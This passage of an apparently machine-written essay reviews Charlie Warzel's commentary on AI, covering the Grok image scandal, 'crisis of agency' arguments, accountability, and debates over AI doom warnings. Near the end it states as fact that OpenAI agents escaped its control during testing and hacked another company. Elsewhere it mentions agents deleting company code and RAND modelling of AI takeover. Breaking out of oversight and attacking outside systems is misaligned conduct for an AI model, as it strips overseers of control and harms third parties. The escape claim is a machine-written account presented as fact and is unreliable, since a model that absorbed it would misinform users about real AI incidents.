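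Musk and Trump said that any action against X would be an attack on free speech. Warzel replied that the harassment was itself restricting speech. Women who objected to the images became targets for more of them, and some trolls were using Grok to bully women off the platform. DiResta and Szóka likewise argued that talk of free speech was obscuring the company's ethical responsibility for real harm. Leaving Grok alone was therefore not a neutral choice, though this doesn't settle where a platform should draw every line.

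X changed the product within about two weeks, so there were some consequences, but Musk himself seems to have lost little. In June, with his rocket company SpaceX about to sell shares to the public, Axios' *Elon Musk's age of impunity* (2026) judged that years of controversy had inured investors to conduct that would normally disqualify a chief executive. Warzel had discussed an earlier Grok scandal six months before this one. In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler in a series of antisemitic posts, he spoke on NPR about what had become of X, in an interview that GBH (2025) carried.

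### What is a human for?

Warzel doesn't single out a villain of this kind in his May 2026 essay, which Crooked Media calls "The Feeling of Control Slipping Away" and The Atlantic ran as *AI Is Causing a Crisis of Agency*. The essay begins with the writer Max Read's 2018 argument that bots had taken over so much of the internet that people could no longer trust anything on it to be what it seemed. Warzel now finds this almost quaint. He describes AI agents that answer email, send texts and occasionally delete a company's code. Computers produce text that trains other computers to sound more human, he writes, while humans "type into the box, scroll, and wait."

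The crisis of agency he describes is that people are becoming more passive in many of the things they do, and can feel it happening. He thinks this is true even of people who like the tools. He writes that the AI boom can be seen as a "massive societal experiment foisted on us by Silicon Valley", with the underlying question "What is a human for?"

He cites a wide range of examples. Meta was laying off large numbers of people to prepare for an AI transformation. Doublespeed, a start-up that runs large numbers of bots to produce online content, advertised itself with the line "Never pay a human again". (Crooked Media's podcast episode on the essay named the wrong company, and Crooked Media later issued a clarification.) Some software developers felt that coding tools were eroding their skills. Executives admitted they could not tell whether their spending on AI was justified. Medical journals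 were publishing more and more invented citations, and Google was preparing agents that would search the web for people and return a single answer.

The most interesting case involves the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. After the magazine Granta published one of the winners, "The Serpent in the Grove", readers began pointing to passages that looked to them like a chatbot's work. Soon people were running two other winning stories through AI detectors. The Commonwealth Foundation first said that none of its winners had used AI, then suggested it was taking another look. AI's boosters took the affair as proof of how good the models had become, while skeptics saw a tipping point for slop. Ordinary readers could no longer read a story without wondering who, or what, had written it, and this would be true even if all three winners had written every word themselves.

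I think the essay groups too many different problems under "a crisis of agency." A worker laid off by Meta has lost a job because of someone else's decision. A developer who stops practicing has made a choice, perhaps under pressure, and can partly reverse it. A reader who has become suspicious of a short story still has the same choices as before. The executive who can't justify the AI budget has, if anything, too much control and too little information. The phrase captures a mood very well, but it makes it harder to say what anyone should do, because each case needs a different response.

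Warzel had been moving toward this for a while. His August 2025 essay on mass delusion borrowed the writer Kyla Scanlon's phrase "End of Predictable Progress" for young people's sense that the usual routes to a stable living no longer work. In Galaxy Brain's *Chris Hayes on Calibrating Your AI Anxiety* (2026), about a week before the agency essay, he explained why he cares so much about writing. Hayes had wondered on his own podcast whether writing might become like home repair, a skill most people once needed and now pay others for. Warzel found this terrifying because he thinks writing and other creative work are how people learn to think, and so the basis for everything else they do. He said a society that gave that up would be "the paperclip maximizer to me", applying the standard image of AI wiping out humanity to a world where everyone is still alive but has nothing to do.

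### Losing control to whom?

When AI safety researchers warn of loss of control, they usually mean AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that people can no longer correct or switch off. In Warzel's essay, though, the machines mostly do what their owners want, and the laid-off worker has lost control to Meta, which still has it.

People can also misjudge how much control they have. A programmer who is delighted with a coding agent may be losing a skill without noticing, and someone who sees a "psyop" behind every odd post may be wrong to feel manipulated. Warzel's evidence is mainly about how people feel. Showing how much control they have actually lost would take other evidence, such as who makes which decisions and whether they can reverse them.

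Some researchers work on a danger between the two. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes how he and the mathematician Alvin Moon modeled the ways AI could erode human agency over time as people hand their decisions to machines. Boudreaux calls agency "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". This danger is close to Warzel's picture of people becoming passive, and it involves no hostile machine. But Boudreaux asks how people would know it was happening. If they might not know, public anxiety is a poor gauge of the danger, which could be greatest where everybody feels fine.

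Warzel has also described a more literal loss of control, though not in the essay. In February he and Favreau discussed Moltbook, a social network that had registered 1.5 million AI agents within days. He laughed at the people who saw the singularity in it, but it bothered him. He imagined agents that each interpret some person's instructions and then act on one another, so that a burst of posts sets off trading algorithms and the stock market falls, or an agent at a bank makes a payment that its customer never wanted and can't get back. In these examples nobody intends harm or is really in charge. They are much closer to what safety researchers study than his worries about short stories are, though they stop well short of human extinction.

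More often, though, he asks who has the power. In a passage that ayjay (2025) quoted, he and Wong wrote that "the whims and desires of wealthy and powerful men" were making life unstable for everyone else. They granted that no other major chatbot had gone as badly wrong as Grok, but said any chatbot's owner could quietly adjust it to favor a point of view. The blogger answered that people might simply not use mainstream AI or social media. That is fair advice for someone worried about biased answers, but it would not have helped the women whose photos strangers gave to Grok, and it doesn't help an employee whose boss has decided to automate the department.

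In a similar complaint, Warzel told Hayes that he did not want Musk, Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg to be the ones forcing him to think about what makes people human while society was still dealing with the mess from what they had built before. He compared them to toddlers who move to another room to make a new mess with their Legos, and said "you got to put away the mess". He also feared that the people for whom AI works best, such as programmers, would make the decisions for everyone else, and that by the time a painter or a writer objected, someone would tell them their work was no longer economically viable.

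Cory Doctorow, a later guest, often says that what matters most about a gadget is who it does things for and who it does them to. Warzel raised much the same question in 2024, when he asked Altman what would protect employees from a health coach that their boss had paid for. Doctorow makes his point in The Atlantic's *How to Think About AI Before It's Too Late*, where he also argues that the boom's dreams of endless growth are unsustainable.

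### What he means by accountability

Warzel tries to hold executives to account through exposure. He names them, asks them questions and reports when they don't answer. With Grok, this put some pressure on the companies, as Apple's letter shows. But he does not think exposure is enough. Discussing the government's release of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, he told Favreau that it was corrosive to show the public what powerful people had done and then do nothing about it, which he summed up as "Yes, we all see it. No, we will not do anything about it."

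Warzel said on PBS that abuse would keep growing unless people lost their jobs and companies faced serious repercussions, beyond "slap on the wrist fines". His interviewer had just cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,444 in 2025. Warzel wanted society to treat such material exactly as it treats abuse material made without AI.

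He also expects companies to have rules and enforce them, with guardrails in the model, staff to maintain them, and app stores that apply their own terms even to a famous customer. Apple's threat suggests that app store enforcement can work quickly, probably because losing the App Store would hurt X at once. But it is an odd remedy for someone worried about concentrated power, since it relies on one very large company to discipline another, privately and only for as long as it chooses.

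Warzel was glad that officials in California and elsewhere were investigating, and he seemed to value the threat of action as much as any particular penalty. But he had little faith in the one statute he discussed, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. It makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a takedown procedure. Asked whether such legislation could keep up with the technology, he said, "Bluntly, I don't think it can." He blamed the speed of AI and the weakness of politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, a co-sponsor, had called the Grok images a clear violation of the law, then within days posted a photo of himself with an arm around Musk. Warzel thought the photo summed up the problem. It is revealing about Cruz, but prosecutors and courts don't need a senator's enthusiasm to enforce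 an existing law.

Warzel doesn't offer a detailed program, and the gaps matter most where the law is unclear. He raised the question of whether AI companies should be liable for what users do with their tools, but left it open. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), called US law on the Grok images "pretty murky" and was unsure whether they counted as nudity. A woman whom Grok has put in a bikini may therefore have suffered the harm that angers Warzel and still have no case under a law on intimate images. Fixing that would mean deciding whether the user, xAI or X is at fault, and whether the offense is making the picture, publishing it or releasing a tool without decent safeguards. It would also mean deciding how large a fine must be to matter to Musk.

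On Warzel's podcast, Hayes came closest to proposing an institutional design when he suggested looking at the Federal Reserve and the Food and Drug Administration. Both let specialists make technical decisions under rules set by elected politicians, so Congress doesn't have to vote on every drug. Warzel responded by asking which political party was better placed to deal with AI, and did not say whether he wanted such an agency. It could check a chatbot's safeguards before release, which would have been useful in December 2025. It would be much less help to a reader who no longer trusts short stories or a developer whose skills are fading, because in those cases no one may have broken a rule.

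Warzel told Favreau in February that he would like to "bump the brakes just a little on everything". He was struck by how fast Moltbook had appeared while he took a day off work, and by the gap between the people building such things and those who had tried ChatGPT once. He did not propose a pause, or say who should slow AI down and what would have to happen before it could speed up again.

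## What do his critics say, and are they right?

Few people have criticized Warzel directly in print. Most of the replies that name him are friendly and come from bloggers and podcasters. He seems to have drawn no criticism from AI company staff and investors, or from the people best known for writing about catastrophic risk, such as the newsletter author Zvi Mowshowitz and the regulars of the forum LessWrong. The more serious objections come from people arguing with someone else, or with the press in general, about a position he at least partly shares.

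### Replies that name him

His reporting with Karen Hao on the OpenAI crisis got the warmest reception. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, called it "outstanding reporting" and thought it strongly supported the theory that a quarrel over commercial speed and safety led to Altman's firing. The praise still seems fair, but the theory looks less complete given what came out later about Sutskever's memos.

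In *My precious*, a blogger reproduced Warzel's Threads post about the OpenAI board and was puzzled to find it persuasive. The blogger did not trust Altman or Microsoft but wrote, "I understand their motivations." The blogger found the people guarding AGI for all humanity harder to understand, and wondered what believing "you're a life-creating god" does to a person. This goes further than Warzel, who only questioned whether the board's camp had thought things through.

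The August 2025 essay on mass delusion drew more responses. The show notes for People vs Algorithms' *Getting Mad At Toasters* call it "a sober reframing" of the state of AI. The closest to an objection was a reply on the blog Yewknee four days after the essay appeared. The blogger, who is "Pro AI" in general, agreed with most of the essay but complained that everyone, apparently including Warzel, was using "AI" to mean large language models, which are only one kind. The blogger thought AI had plenty of room to grow even if language models "may be hitting a ceiling". The blogger also wanted some way to hold companies accountable for products that are merely good enough, but didn't know what it would look like.

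The one self-described AI supporter who answered Warzel disputed his vocabulary but accepted his forecast, which has turned out to be the weakest part of the essay.

### Did he underrate the technology?

Yascha Mounk makes a general case against people who dismiss AI in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, though he does not mention Warzel. Mounk, a political scientist who publishes the magazine Persuasion, compares the arrival of AI to the Industrial Revolution and accuses much of the mainstream press of focusing on minor issues while overlooking a far larger one. His main example is Jia Tolentino of The New Yorker, who called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT.

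Mounk describes three kinds of denial. Some writers say AI is incompetent, some say it only matches patterns, and some say it won't affect the economy much. The first doesn't fit Warzel well, since he called the models useful for coding in the same essay that made fun of GPT-5's mistakes. The third fits him even less. He thinks AI has already reshaped the economy, and by May 2026 he feared it would put a great many people out of work, a fear Mounk shares.

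The second kind does describe Warzel. When he wrote in 2025 that the models don't think but predict and arrange tokens, he was using what Mounk calls the "stochastic parrot" argument, after a 2021 paper that described language models as repeating human language according to statistics. Mounk accepts this description of the mechanism but says it doesn't matter, because a chatbot that can do in moments what took skilled people weeks will change the world however it does it. He adds that human intelligence may itself depend on matching patterns. That claim is more speculative, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because knowing how a model produces its answers tells us very little about how good they can get.

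The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* attacks Warzel's Atlantic colleague Tyler Austin Harper on similar grounds. Harper had written that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and the column advised him to download Claude Code, which Warzel has done.

In August 2025 Warzel saw little evidence that AI models would evolve without a research leap. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Models that can do this are plainly more advanced than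 the ones Warzel was writing about.

Someone defending him could say that he left room for a leap, and there may have been one, but the most likely candidate came before his essay. His colleague Matteo Wong (2026), in *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, dates the start of the current crisis to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced a "reasoning model" trained to work through long problems in science, mathematics and coding. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek raced to launch their own. By August 2025, the evidence Warzel said was missing had been public for eleven months. Later discoveries may also have mattered, but his claim was about the evidence available at the time, and it was wrong.

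Warzel has a better case on what the models would be bad at. He asked whether they would ever develop the creative ingenuity behind human intelligence. The answer appears to be yes in mathematics but is still unclear in prose, which he cares about much more. Mowshowitz writes in the table of contents of the same newsletter that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. Mathematical proofs can be verified about as well as anything can, and Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks where someone can verify the answer and what it can do on open-ended ones.

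"Good enough" also still fairly describes many users' experience of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that most people found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of its builders feared it could destroy humanity. Warzel was wrong to treat ordinary users' experience as a guide to where the technology would stop improving.

Warzel's best reply to the optimists is that his worry about harm and power doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan help his case because they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, yet still put institutions first. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They want institutional reform, and they think society's ability to absorb shocks is the most neglected defense.

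Mounk gives a good example of this. He says AI can match the most skilled doctors at tasks such as interpreting complicated test results, yet medicine has changed little because regulation is strict and doctors have strong reasons to avoid being replaced. He compares these obstacles to a dam that won't hold forever. But because of them, somebody also has to decide when a hospital or an employer starts relying on AI, and that decision matters more as models improve.

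The optimists therefore refute his forecast of a plateau and his argument from how the models work. They also weaken his picture of a society that bears all the burdens and gets none of the grand benefits it was promised, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a major result. His complaints about consent and accountability still hold, and rapid progress probably makes them more urgent.

### What if a warning is true?

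Another prediction in the 2025 essay was wrong. Warzel feared that if AI was merely good enough, too few people would recognize "what's really being built" until it was too late. By September 2026, a great many people were paying attention because insiders were telling them that AI was becoming too good.

Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had 159 million views two or three days later, when the technology columnist Casey Newton (2026) wrote about it in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for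 aligning a superintelligence with what people intend.

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks people should take such warnings seriously, though he grants most of what a skeptic would say about them. He calls AI companies "flawed messengers" and says people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture their regulators. He also understands why the mainstream dismissed existential risk as fantasy.

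Newton was not answering Warzel, who has usually taken people's fear of AI to be sincere. But remarks like Warzel's in February about "good marketing" can lead readers to discount everything the labs say about danger, including true warnings, which can sound exactly like sales pitches.

The marketing theory does not easily explain Coxon. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he told Axios that he had not been at Anthropic long enough for his shares to vest, so he would not profit if his warnings raised the company's value. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying "This is not a marketing stunt" and reported his claim that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. That would be the opposite of hype, though outsiders have only his word for what people told him. Hubinger's record also counts against the theory, because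 he was already giving similar warnings in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed and long before Anthropic was worth $965 billion.

None of this shows that they are right. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and Axios said that inside a lab "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It also asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. That number would also be rough, but hardly anyone would want Boeing to carry on as before.

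The size of the audience doesn't show whether the warning is true either. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over much the same concerns, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

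Lichtenberg's other explanation is that anger about electricity bills made people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. If he is right, this weakens part of Warzel's argument, because Warzel had feared that arguments about AI's future would distract people from its present harms. Polls showed the public turning against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. This evidence is mostly about timing, so it can't establish what caused what, but it suggests that concern about present harms and concern about extinction can grow together.

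People also had evidence beyond insiders' opinions, since OpenAI had disclosed that summer that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during testing and hacked another company.

Some of Warzel's colleagues were quicker to take the alarm seriously. Three days after the mass-delusion essay, The Atlantic published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), whose subtitle called the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss". A year later Wong asked whether it was time to panic. Wong shares many of Warzel's concerns and has sometimes written with him, but read the warnings differently.

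The objection is right about the marketing remark, but it strengthens Warzel's demand for evidence. People can wait and see if a company can't prove that its product will cure diseases, but waiting is a poor test when the company's own head of alignment science thinks the product might kill everyone. In that case, the company ought to show that the product is safe before going further. Warzel has mostly applied his standard to promises. If he also applied it to dangers, his position would be fairly close to that of the people he finds too preoccupied with doom.

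### Who gets to write the rules

In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Matt Stoller (2026), who writes about corporate power, worries about the opposite mistake. He says executives at the top AI companies have "engineered a slow-motion panic". According to the essay's subhead, the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs it. Alongside the alarm, he notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make many worried employees rich, while the companies were probably still unprofitable and facing cheaper Chinese competitors.

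Coxon's case doesn't support the word "engineered". A researcher who has no vested shares and accuses two companies of recklessness would be an odd person for either company to use. Stoller concedes that AI's capabilities are improving and that "some dangerous events" have happened. But his argument about rules doesn't require a conspiracy. People who are sincerely frightened of AI may still think that only they understand it well enough to regulate it, and politicians may believe them.

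The early response in Congress was more mixed than Stoller's headline implies. Newton describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban companies from developing superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Newton did not know whether the bill had much chance. But Sanders argued for it by citing AI leaders' own admissions that they don't fully understand the technology, which shows that companies can't control how others use their statements about the dangers of their products.

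Writers on the left disagreed about whether this was an opportunity. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Her argument is very close to Warzel's 2025 complaint about holding the discussion on the industry's terms. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Brian Merchant (2026) flatly rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks fear of it may help the movement against big technology companies. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, David Futrelle (2026) takes the danger literally and wants aggressive regulation.

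Futrelle's combination seems the most sensible of the three. Companies shouldn't get to write the rules on the strength of false warnings, and if the warnings are true, it would be reckless to leave the rules to companies that are racing each other. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* similarly asks why private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Warzel's concern with accountability doesn't depend on who is right about doom, and he gains nothing by explaining the warnings away.

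### How common are the harms?

Warzel writes essays about how a period feels and supports them with striking cases. These cases can show that a harm exists and what it is like, but not how common it is. This may be the most obvious problem with his method, and no critic seems to have raised it.

The 2025 essay mentions a farmers' market seller who jokes that AI can't grow blueberries and a woman at an airport who asked ChatGPT for makeup recommendations. Warzel says that nearly everyone he overhears sounds resigned to AI, which may well be true of those people. He also reports that people have had delusional breakdowns, or ended up in involuntary psychiatric care, after forming relationships with chatbots. He acknowledges that these stories have become "a cottage industry", and that a forum for people with AI boyfriends may not represent most users.

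The number of stories is a poor measure of the risk for a product this popular. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million users had a breakdown of this kind. The rate would be one in 100,000, and a newspaper could still print a new case every day for more than two and a half years. The true figure could be much lower or much higher, since many families would never talk to a reporter. Measuring the risk would require counts of cases and users, and an estimate of how many of the people affected would have become ill without a chatbot.

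His claims about mood have the same problem, although mood is his subject. In the essay he cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The poll also found that many workers felt confident about their own jobs. These results give some support to the idea that unease is widespread, but rather less to his claim about the defining emotion of the era. The essay on agency has a similar gap, because a collection of examples can illustrate a trend but not establish it. Even a friendly summary from Crooked Media says that the essay "illustrates the myriad ways AI is driving people insane".

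In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, Josh May offers a harsher explanation for weak criticism of AI in general. He thinks anxious and angry intellectuals want reasons to condemn the technology, and that writers get attention by supplying them. His explanation has the same flaw as dismissing a lab's warning as marketing, because an incentive to say something doesn't make it false. Critics would be fairer to Warzel if they asked which of his conclusions need numbers to support them.

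Some of Warzel's arguments don't depend on how many people are harmed. A woman whose photo strangers altered with Grok has a complaint against them, and perhaps against xAI, however many other victims there are. But Warzel also wants society to focus on the problems that exist now, which requires choosing among them. A government deciding whether to spend money on chatbot delusions, lost skills or mass layoffs needs to know how many people each one affects and how badly. Warzel could use such figures for Grok, because Reuters and others had counted the requests and the images. His essays on delusion and agency contain no comparable figures, so a reader can accept every example in them and still not know which problem to tackle first.
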